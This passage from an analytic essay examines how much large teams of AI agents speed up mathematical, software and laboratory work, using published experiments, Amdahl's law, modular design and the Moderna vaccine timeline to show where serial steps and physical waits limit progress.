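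The drop at seven agents was largely due to time limits. GPT-5-mini timed out about three times per run with one agent and 50 times with seven. The agents worked one after another in separate roles, such as exploring, solving, testing and approving, so each new role lengthened the shortest route to an answer. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding stages to a chain, but provides little evidence about agents that work at the same time.

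The checking did not make the teams reliable either. A GPT-5-mini team failed at least once on more than half of the tasks that it solved in other runs. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents tended to accept the first agent's interpretation of the task, and suggest telling the testers to look for faults.

They also ran a team of five agents on the much stronger GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved 71.5% of the tasks, but they did not run that model alone in the same setup. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers teams of up to 30 agents, but its main results come from a small Qwen model, and it tests its strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on its own. Neither study can show how much a strong model gains from working in a team.

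Adding equipment can also speed up a team less than expected. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes agents that ran experiments on training a small language model. Giving the same agents four graphics processors instead of one cut the time per experiment by a factor of 2.18. The training took only a few minutes, and the extra processors did not shorten the agents' reasoning. By Amdahl's law, a speedup of 2.18 corresponds to a serial fraction of about 28%, so even unlimited processors would give a speedup of only about 3.6.

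### What better models could change

The difference between parallel and serial projects should last after the models in these experiments become obsolete, because it comes from dependencies between subtasks.

The losses from teamwork are much less permanent. Agents would not overwrite each other's files if each edited its own copy and software merged the changes, or if the software let only one agent claim each subtask, as it did for volunteers in the Equational Theories Project. An orchestrator that recognised a PlanCraft task as a single chain of steps could give it all to one worker, which would remove most of the loss but bring no speedup. Kim and colleagues tested the models as released, with the same instructions for each, so training models for teamwork might improve the results considerably.

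Teaching agents to question each other's answers would do less to reduce the errors that copies of the same model share. A developer might need to train several different models to avoid those errors.

The effect of team size is the hardest to predict. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns grew as roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. For a thousand agents, their formula gives about 400,000 turns on a task that takes one agent about seven. But they fitted the formula to systems of up to about four agents working on one small task, and a thousand agents on a large, nearly decomposable project would have no reason to communicate so much. They would still have to work out where the project divides. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' study, the only teams that usually saved time were those for which the experimenters had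 already done this.

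## What have large groups of AI agents achieved, and where did they stall?

Developers have given real projects to groups of agents much larger than the teams in controlled experiments. They rarely ran a single agent on the same project for comparison, so most of these projects show what a group can finish but not how much time it saved.

### Thousands of separate problems

The largest set of results comes from work that needed almost no coordination. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had been given about 4,000 problems. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one agent answering one prompt, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports.

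The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. If that computing took three hours to run, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, one agent would have needed 500 days to attempt all 4,000 problems, while 4,000 agents working in parallel could have finished in about three hours. The effort took weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI has not published a total cost.

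The number of results therefore came mainly from trying many problems rather than working on each for long. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions two exceptions to the standard procedure, including a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

The 372 families are about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but that is not quite a success rate, because OpenAI published the results it considered significant and has not said which problems the model failed to solve. People also chose the problems, wrote the prompts and organised the papers.

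Most of the results still need independent checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, the language volunteers used in the Equational Theories Project. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Engadget reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims about single agents solving problems from one prompt as unverified until others can use the model to replicate them.

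### Trying the same problems again

The research organisation Epoch AI ran a smaller but more transparent test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, all of which he considered important and difficult. Five AI models each made one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and had to submit a proof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in about 15 and 16 hours, and the other four models solved none.

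Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup. The table includes the official attempts and is based on figures from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 |
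| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had a 7% chance of success, the probability of failing all 172 attempts at the other problems would have been about two in a million. Its chances clearly differed a lot between problems, so the simple formula for repeated attempts does not apply.

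Copies of the model did not always solve a problem the same way, even if they tend to fail on the same problems. Bloom's first impression was that the six solutions to problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contained three.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch estimates that the official run cost roughly $20,000, but this is probably too low, because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices and Epoch used stand-in prices that were about half the real ones. At the real prices, each failed attempt cost $545 to $572, which would put the official run nearer $37,000. Even so, more than $180,000 of further spending added at most three solutions.

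A newer model seems to have helped more than repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's collection of manuscripts. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI hasn't said how many attempts it made at those problems or how much computing each took. Epoch's agents also had the extra task of writing their proofs in Lean. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines in Lean, so some of Epoch's failed attempts may have contained good ideas the agent could not formalise within its budget.

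### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI used a very different arrangement for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether, under the standard equations of fluid motion, a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI began on 1 September by giving several famous problems to groups of agents that could communicate within their group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. It also used its Codex software to collect the most useful findings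 from each group and wrote new prompts based on them.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check the proof in Lean. OpenAI doesn't give a dollar cost, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says the effort reportedly used millions of dollars of computing.

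Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would add up to about a century of work, although the group may not have been that large from the start. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Ten thousand agents make about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one recipient, at most about 5% of the pairs ever communicated. This suggests that most agents didn't need to talk to most others, even on a single proof.

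Some of the work also had to be done in sequence, however many agents were available. Agents could not use the solution to the simpler problem until one of them had found it, and the Lean work had to wait for a proof. People decided when to move agents and when to share findings. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

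OpenAI does not report trying the problem with 100 or 1,000 agents, so outsiders cannot tell how much the last 9,000 contributed. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the work, which makes the effect of the number of agents even harder to isolate. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) presumes that the same model later wrote the 722 manuscripts, mostly with one agent per problem. If so, a much smaller group might have been enough for Navier–Stokes, although it may have been harder than most of those problems.

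Extra agents may also help by finding mistakes. Scientific American describes another OpenAI proof for which the model was prompted to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel. The magazine says having many AIs communicate is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references.

### The compiler team that met the same bug

The parts of a software project usually depend on one another more than the problems on a list of mathematical problems do. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a *compiler*, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000.

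The agents had no manager and could not message each other. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by creating a small file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and started a new session. Changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts.

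This worked well while the compiler was failing many unrelated tests, because each agent could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program.

The agents then stalled when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents progressed no faster than one, because compiling the kernel was effectively a single task and only the first bug was visible. Progress resumed when Carlini used an existing compiler to test different parts of the kernel separately, which gave each agent its own bugs to find.

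The claim files could not have prevented this stall. They stop two agents from taking the same task, which helps only when there is more than one useful task to take. Better communication might have stopped the agents from overwriting each other's work, but 15 of them would still have had nothing useful to do on the kernel until someone found a way to expose more bugs at once.

Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests, but the agents still couldn't remove several limitations. For example, one part of the compiler's output was over 60 kilobytes, although Linux allows only 32, so the team used the standard compiler, GCC, for that part. The finished compiler could build a working version of Linux, but the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

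The agents wrote the compiler, while Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the working environment. The tests had to be nearly perfect because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. The compiler expert Chris Lattner, quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, was fairly favourable, judging the result closer to a "competent textbook implementation" than to an experimental research compiler.

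### Planning the work in advance

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported similar difficulties in long-running experiments. It first let agents of equal status coordinate through a shared file, where they locked a task while working on it. Agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. When Cursor replaced the locks with a looser system, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

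Cursor then divided its agents into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which completed the tasks without talking to each other. Hundreds of agents organized this way wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. This suggests that the earlier agents were held back more by the lack of a plan than by a lack of ability, although the line count doesn't show that the browser was good.

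Moving an existing program to another programming language should be easier to divide among agents than writing a new one, because the old version already shows what each part has to do and how the parts fit together. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner reported moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust. The port involved 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days with about 50 agent workflows. That is roughly 49,000 lines a day, compared with 7,000 for the C compiler, although lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

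### Training a model to shorten the critical path

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, to divide work itself. A main agent can create sub-agents and give them tasks to do at the same time. Training such a model is difficult because it may keep doing everything in sequence, which is safer. If the developer rewards it just for creating sub-agents, it may create many that do nothing useful.

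Moonshot therefore measures *critical steps*. The main agent's work consists of stages, and in each stage it may start several sub-agents. The measure adds the main agent's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent in each stage:

critical steps = Σₜ (mₜ + maxᵢ sₜ,ᵢ)

Here mₜ is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t, and sₜ,ᵢ is the number its i-th sub-agent takes.

Suppose the main agent takes two steps to plan, starts three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then takes three steps to combine their results. The total is 57 steps, but only 35 are critical (2 + 30 + 3). Creating ten more sub-agents for trivial tasks would not reduce the number of critical steps, but splitting the longest task into two independent 15-step tasks would reduce it to 20. A division therefore scores better on this measure when it would shorten the job, provided that all steps take about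 the same time.

Moonshot reported that groups of up to 100 sub-agents could finish tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. This is the developer's best case, not an average. If that speedup took 100 sub-agents, Amdahl's law implies that about 21% of the work had to be done serially, so the speedup would stay below five times however many sub-agents were added.

Agents can also start coordinating without anyone arranging it. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had done so, exchanging over 70,000 messages.

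### When people have to catch up

Waiting for people delays mathematics as well as the work at Anthropic, because an expert can take much longer to read a proof than an agent took to write it. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts are more than 100 pages long, and Hindustan Times expects mathematicians to need years to work out exactly what they contain.

Adamczewski and Bloom report that First Proof, an earlier test, used 30 expert referees to review 39 AI submissions, with two or three referees for each. At the same workload per referee, OpenAI's remaining 719 manuscripts would need about 550 referees. That is probably an underestimate, because mathematicians had already solved the First Proof problems with short proofs.

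Lean can automate much of the checking for correctness. thezvi argues that mathematicians would have found many more errors by now if the proofs were unreliable, but finding few errors so soon after publication was only moderate evidence that papers of that length were reliable. Lean's checks also don't show why a proof matters or how to use its ideas elsewhere. Bloom says people have not yet properly digested even the five solutions that Epoch obtained, all of which passed Lean's checks.

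Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process 1.3 times as fast, with no change in the other steps, Amdahl's law would imply that coding had originally taken about 36% of the time. Even instant coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times as frequent unless testing, review and the other steps also became faster. This is a rough illustration, because the study measured amounts of output and 180% was its highest figure.

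## Can tightly linked work be rearranged so that it divides?

Carlini's stalled compiler team started making progress again because he changed how the job was divided, not because he added agents. Managers can often rearrange other jobs, but this usually takes extra labour, gives a worse result, or both.

### Fixing the interfaces first

The aircraft maker's manager could limit the wing to 8 tonnes and the engines to 4 tonnes at the start, so that the wing and engine teams don't have to keep exchanging weights. A wing that can carry 4-tonne engines weighs 8 tonnes, and engines for an 8-tonne wing weigh 3.6 tonnes, so each team can meet its limit without talking to the other. The limits change the teams' interdependence from reciprocal to pooled.

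The limits make the aircraft about 0.27 tonnes heavier than it would be if the teams had kept adjusting. They also rest on a guess about what the teams will find. If the engines needed an extra tonne of cooling equipment, they would weigh 4.6 tonnes, and the wing team would have to redesign its wing.

Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, list parallel work as one of three purposes of dividing a design into modules, along with making complexity manageable and allowing for an uncertain future. They call decisions like the weight limits *design rules*. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* explains that designers of "hidden" modules must obey these rules, but their other decisions don't affect the rest of the design.

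The best-known advice on where to put the interfaces comes from *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972). Its example is a program that makes an index by repeatedly moving the first word of each line to the end, then sorting all the resulting lines alphabetically. The line "Cats chase mice" also gives "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase".

Most programmers would write one module for each step, such as reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing. These modules would share one table of stored text, so changing how it stores characters would mean changing every module. Parnas instead gave one module sole responsibility for storage. The others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word, and don't depend on how the text is stored. This is *information hiding*, in which each module hides one design decision from the others,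 preferably one likely to change.

In the first version, the programmers have to design the table formats together before they can work separately. In the second, they only have to agree on the names, inputs and outputs of some functions, so separate work can start much earlier. However, the second version runs more slowly if every request for a character is a separate call to another module. Parnas also admitted that he had specified too much in one interface by fixing the order of the shifted lines, which ruled out a version of the program that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

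Design rules fail when they leave out something that matters. The Innovation Show, a podcast, gives Clark's example of the Chevrolet Vega, a small car that shook itself apart on the test track. General Motors had decades of unwritten knowledge about how to fit the parts of big cars together, but that knowledge did not apply to small ones.

AI agents have similar trouble with unwritten decisions. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents each write half of the functions in a small program unit, without seeing how the unit stored its data. The combined code passed 58% of its tests when the agents had full written descriptions, and 25% when they had only the functions' names and inputs. A single agent that could see the storage passed 89% and 56%, respectively. The experiment exaggerates the problem because the agents had instructions to store data in different formats,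 one always as lists and the other always as dictionaries. Copies with the same habits would presumably clash less often.

### Checking each part separately

With a reliable check, a manager can accept each part without knowing who made it or how. The check might be a proof checker, a set of tests or a *reference implementation*, an existing program whose output the new one should match. Lean was the proof checker in the Equational Theories Project, and an existing compiler was the reference implementation for Carlini's agents. Somebody usually has to build much of the check before the parallel work can begin.

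Checked proofs combine safely. If one instance proves A and another proves that A implies B, then B is true, and nothing a third instance proves can change that. Software is different because one part can change something that another part relies on.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example of two changes to a shop's price system. The first makes the system keep a copy of each price it looks up, and delete the copy when someone updates that price. The second adds bulk updates, which change many prices at once directly in the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without any conflict in the code's text. But if someone looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the system still returns 100, because the bulk update doesn't delete the copy.

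In tasks built to produce such failures, when an agent wrote a change without seeing the other one, the combination failed in 97% of runs. A message describing the other change prevented 82% of these failures, but it could be written only after that change was finished. On real pairs of changes to Django, a widely used web framework, only one of 834 runs failed this way. Xia and colleagues think human developers and reviewers had already made those changes compatible, so neither failure rate shows how often unreviewed parallel work fails.

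Testing each part separately may not help much when the parts need the same piece of code. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents one request each. The requests seemed to require incompatible edits to the same code, although one solution could satisfy both. Even when each agent could run the tests for its own request, the combined code satisfied both requests in only 38% of cases. A single agent with both requests and all the tests succeeded in 98% of cases.

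One remedy is to test the parts together as well, but a hundred changes make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and some failures may appear only when three or more changes are combined. Testing all hundred at once is quicker, but if that test fails, someone has to work out which changes caused it.

### Preparing for every outcome

While a job waits for a result, spare instances can prepare a response to each possible result. Processors have long done something similar. As *Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning* (2025) explains, they carry out instructions before it is clear whether those instructions will be needed, and undo the work if they are not.

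If each step has b possible results, d steps have bᵈ possible sequences of results. N instances that prepare one sequence each can therefore cover about

d = log N / log b

steps. The depth of a game search without pruning follows the same formula.

| Instances | Steps covered, 2 results each | Steps covered, 10 results each | Steps covered, 1,000 results each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
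| 1,000,000 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 9 | 3 |

The last column would apply to a measurement that matters to three digits. In every column, all but one of the prepared sequences are wasted.

Suppose a company has to make 20 filings to a court. An instance needs seven days to write each one, the right text depends on all the court's earlier answers, and the court takes a day to answer yes or no. One instance working alone needs 160 days. If many instances work in parallel, they can start each filing a week before the last answer it depends on arrives. Up to seven answers are then unknown, so they write up to 128 versions, one for each combination of answers. Each new answer lets them drop half of the remaining versions, so at most 254 instances work at once (128 + 64 + ... + 2), and the company finishes in 27 days.

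But this assumes that an instance can write each filing without reading the previous one. If each filing builds on the previous text, the instances can save only the days they would have spent waiting for the court. The job then takes 141 days, and even a million instances would not shorten it, because the method can overlap thinking with waiting but can't run dependent steps of thinking in parallel.

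The instances must also be able to list the possible answers. If the court answers "no, because of a precedent neither side mentioned", none of the 128 versions will fit. But the instances don't have to cover every sequence if some are unlikely. Suppose there are 20 answers, and the expected one is 90% likely each time. There are 1,351 sequences with at most three unexpected answers, and the real sequence has an 87% chance of being among them.

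Preparation is also limited to work that does no harm if the guess is wrong, such as drafting several versions of a treaty before a government signs one. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) describes AI agents that predict the next step and start it early, but only if that step just reads information, as a database query does. *AOSpec* (2026) also allows some actions that change things, if the software can isolate and reverse their effects.

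### Breaking reasoning into small pieces

The research organisation Ought studied a more ambitious idea called *factored cognition*. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes it as solving difficult problems by combining small contributions from people or AI agents "who don't know the big picture". The hypothesis is that someone can repeatedly split a hard question into simpler ones until each makes sense to a person who has never seen the original.

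Between September and November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work on mathematical puzzles in relay. In *solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans explain that each player had ten minutes to read the notes and code so far, add something and pass them on. The players started 40 puzzles, each of which would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. They solved four after a total of 48 hours of work.

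One puzzle passed through 41 players without anyone fixing a one-line mistake in the code. One participant recalled notes so long that reading them took the whole ten minutes. This participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The players were new to the method, puzzles averaged only about seven turns, and Goldhaber and Evans did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone. An AI instance can also read ten pages of notes in seconds. Because the players worked one after another, the relay tested whether people can work with little context, not whether they can finish sooner by working at the same time.

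A different problem for early language models was that small errors added up. EleutherAI had GPT-3 solve nested arithmetic problems one step at a time, and the model got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that voting on every step can prevent errors in a very long task. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes.

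For each move, several instances of a small model received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other, and it threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. If each vote is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of accepting the right answer with a lead of k votes is

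1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a mistake is about one in a billion per move, or 0.1% for the whole puzzle. The system made no mistakes, but one move took 18 rounds of voting, which shows that the votes were not perfectly independent.

The extra instances made the work more reliable but no faster, because each move starts from the position the last one produced. If each vote took one second, the puzzle would take 12 days no matter how many instances voted.

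The puzzle itself does divide, however. The ten largest disks make the same 1,023 moves as in a ten-disk puzzle, and between those moves the ten smallest disks have to move as a stack from one known peg to another. Once one instance has worked out the large disks' moves, 1,024 others can each plan one journey of the small stack at the same time. This cuts the number of moves that must be worked out in sequence from about a million to about 2,046. But somebody has to notice this structure first, and Meyerson and colleagues did not test whether their method could find it. They gave the agents the strategy in order to study execution separately from insight.

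### Could enough labour replace a single mind?

One argument that most work can be rearranged so that it divides starts from the fact that each worker in a modern economy needs to know very little. Meyerson and colleagues point out that about a billion people contribute to making an iPhone, and hardly any of them could explain how it works. Firms stop dividing work when writing the rules, building the checks and duplicating effort would cost more than the division would save. Cheap AI labour would let them divide it much further. For example, instances could draft a hundred sets of design rules, build a trial version under each and keep the one whose parts fit together best.

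Different AI instances could take different steps of tightly linked work by passing notes to each other. Even a brilliant scientist holds only a few things in mind at once and relies on notes for the rest. But the instances might still have to take the steps one after another.

The opposing argument is that in some problems, nobody can tell which pieces belong together without already having the answer. For example, if a project has collected 1,000 facts, the insight may be that five of them fit together, although any four look unremarkable. A manager couldn't deliberately send those five facts to one instance without already having had the insight. Examining every set of five would mean going through about 8.25 trillion sets, or more than eight million for each of a million instances. Someone who knows all 1,000 facts well may notice the connection without this search.

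With three facts instead of five, there are only 166 million sets, or 166 per instance, so labour could easily replace the insight. The dispute is therefore partly about how many considerations an important insight combines, and whether smaller combinations give any hint that the search is on the right track.

Mediratta and colleagues compared one Claude Opus 4.8 agent with two on 85 pairs of programming requests. The table gives the share of pairs for which the final code satisfied both requests when the agents had no access to the tests.

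| Arrangement | Requests that need the same code | Requests that need a shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two at once, both knowing both requests, with messages | 56% | 83% |
| Two in turn, each knowing its own request | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, each knowing its own request, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

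Most of the gap closed when both agents knew both requests, which suggests that the main problem was missing information rather than the use of two agents. But on requests that needed the same code, the informed pair used 2.74 times as many tokens as one agent. The requests were also short enough for either agent to read both, so the study can't show what happens when a problem is too large for one agent to read in full.

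A better experiment would use new problems whose answers a program can check, each built so that the solution combines a known number of facts, from two to perhaps twenty. One instance would get all the facts. Teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 would get the same facts divided among them at random, and each member could read only a limited amount, including messages. The limit would have to apply to any planner too, because a planner who read everything could reach the insight alone and leave only routine work for the team.

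The experimenters would need to record time as well as success, because a team that solves a problem by passing notes down a long chain has not saved time. If more instances can substitute for a single mind, larger teams should catch up with the lone instance even when the answer combines many facts. Otherwise, the lone instance's lead should grow with the number of facts, and adding instances to the team should hardly reduce it.

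## How far do experiments and physical operations limit the pace?

AI instances may still have to wait for cells to grow, equipment to arrive or a regulator to answer, however well they divide the thinking on a project. Much scientific and industrial work is done in repeated rounds, each of which includes a wait like this.

### Rounds, waits and capacity

Suppose a project needs 30 rounds, each with one week of thought and two weeks of waiting for an experiment. It takes 90 weeks. If AI instances did all the thinking instantly, it would still take 60 weeks, a speedup of only 1.5 times. More instances would then help only if they found a way to reduce the number of rounds or shorten the waits.

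Running more experiments in each round can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose every experiment has two possible results, and each result leads to a different next experiment. A sequence of five experiments then has 31 possible experiments (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). A team that ran all 31 at once would learn in one round what would otherwise take five. The project would need six rounds and 12 weeks of waiting, but it would use 186 experiments instead of 30. If the laboratory had room for only ten experiments at a time, each round would take four batches, and the waiting would rise to 48 weeks.

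In general, the project takes

R(t + w⌈n/c⌉)

where R is the number of rounds, t the thinking time per round, w the latency of one experiment, n the number of experiments per round and c the number the laboratory can run at once. The brackets mean that n/c is rounded up.

| Change to the project | Rounds | Thinking per round (weeks) | Waiting per round (weeks) | Total (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
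| None | 30 | 1 | 2 | 90 |
| Instant thinking | 30 | 0 | 2 | 60 |
| Instant thinking, experiments twice as fast | 30 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Instant thinking, 31 experiments per round, room for all | 6 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Instant thinking, 31 experiments per round, room for ten | 6 | 0 | 8 | 48 |

For some problems, measuring more in each round reduces the number of rounds by more than this. The hospitals testing two drugs needed only a few large rounds, while the team searching the creased surface needed many, no matter how much it measured in each.

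### A vaccine in 342 days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how these limits worked in a project with almost unlimited support. Most of the dates below come from testimony by the company's president, Hoge (2021), in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*, and the date of the finished design comes from a Moderna press release.

| Date in 2020 | Day | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence |
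| 13 January | 2 | Researchers finalise the vaccine's sequence |
| 7 February | 27 | Moderna completes the first batch for human trials |
| 16 March | 65 | First volunteer receives a dose (phase 1) |
| 29 May | 139 | Phase 2 begins |
| Late July | about 200 | Phase 3 begins |
| 30 November | 324 | Moderna announces 94% efficacy |
| 18 December | 342 | US regulator authorises emergency use |

Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took two days, so an instant design would have saved less than 1% of the development time. But the design was quick because Moderna had already done much of the thinking. It had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015, identified the virus's spike protein as a good target, and spent years developing the fatty particles that carry the vaccine into cells.

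A vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies in the government's vaccine programme saved time. They ran some animal studies alongside human trials, and those that reached phase 3 started it before phase 1 had finished. One company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of the usual six months or so. Moderna arranged large-scale manufacturing in May and June 2020, before it knew whether its vaccine worked. This allowed it to deliver 17.8 million doses by the end of the year, but the doses would have been worthless if the vaccine had failed. By the end of 2020, the US government had committed about $13 billion to the whole programme.

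Other stages had to wait for the human body to respond. *From Bench to the Clinic* explains that volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and that researchers counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose. No volunteer could therefore provide evidence of protection until 42 days after the first dose.

The trial then had to wait until enough volunteers fell ill. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports 185 cases among those who received a placebo and 11 among those who received the vaccine, with 30,420 volunteers split equally between the two groups. Adding volunteers shortens this wait because they are all exposed to the virus at the same time. At the same infection rate, twice as many volunteers would have produced the same total of 196 cases in about half the time.

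A trial of a more effective vaccine also needs fewer cases of illness to show that the vaccine works. If a vaccine does nothing, each case is equally likely to come from the vaccine or placebo group, so the chance that the first ten all come from the placebo group is about one in a thousand. A perfect vaccine would produce that result every time. A vaccine that prevents half of all illness would typically need nearly 90 cases to give equally strong evidence. An AI system that designed more effective vaccines could therefore shorten trials without changing how anyone runs them.

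The wait for side effects was harder to shorten. The emergency authorisations relied on a median of two months of monitoring after vaccination, and a full licence typically requires at least six months for everyone in the trial. According to GAO, most side effects appear within six or seven weeks. Biology sets those weeks, and the rest of the wait comes from rules that protect people against rarer or later harm.

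The longest delay that different decisions might have avoided was the roughly 130 days between the first human dose and the start of phase 3. If phase 3 had begun on the same day as phase 1 and taken just as long, the authorisation could have come in early August. But thousands of people would have received a vaccine never tested in humans, and Moderna might not have had enough doses for them. All six companies in the programme tested their vaccines on small groups first.

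After vaccines were authorised, manufacturing capacity became the main limit. One vaccine factory waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. At Moderna, filling vials held up production, so the company studied putting more doses in each vial and planned to allow up to 15 per vial. A change like this can add capacity faster than building a new factory, but it still needed the regulator's approval.

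### Laboratories run by AI

The same model applies to laboratories where AI systems choose the experiments and robots carry them out. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell components instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed a set of mixtures, Ginkgo's robots made them and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next set.

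| Round | Plates | Different mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 |

These add up to 28,008 mixtures, slightly fewer than the 29,527 that Smith and colleagues state. The best one produced the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

The mixtures usually had to incubate for 20 hours. If all the plates in a round had incubated together, six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation, but the project took six months. The last three rounds went faster but still took two months, or about 20 days each. Incubation therefore accounted for only a small part of the time, and a laboratory with more machines and better automation might have finished much sooner. Incubation itself sometimes stretched to 30 hours because the laboratory was busy.

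Between rounds, people also prepared and loaded the ingredients, wrote the robots' protocols, bought new chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and cell extract used in every mixture. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. The cost fell sharply in that round, but with so many changes at once, it is hard to tell how much GPT-5 had learned from the earlier experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers only one protein and one production system.

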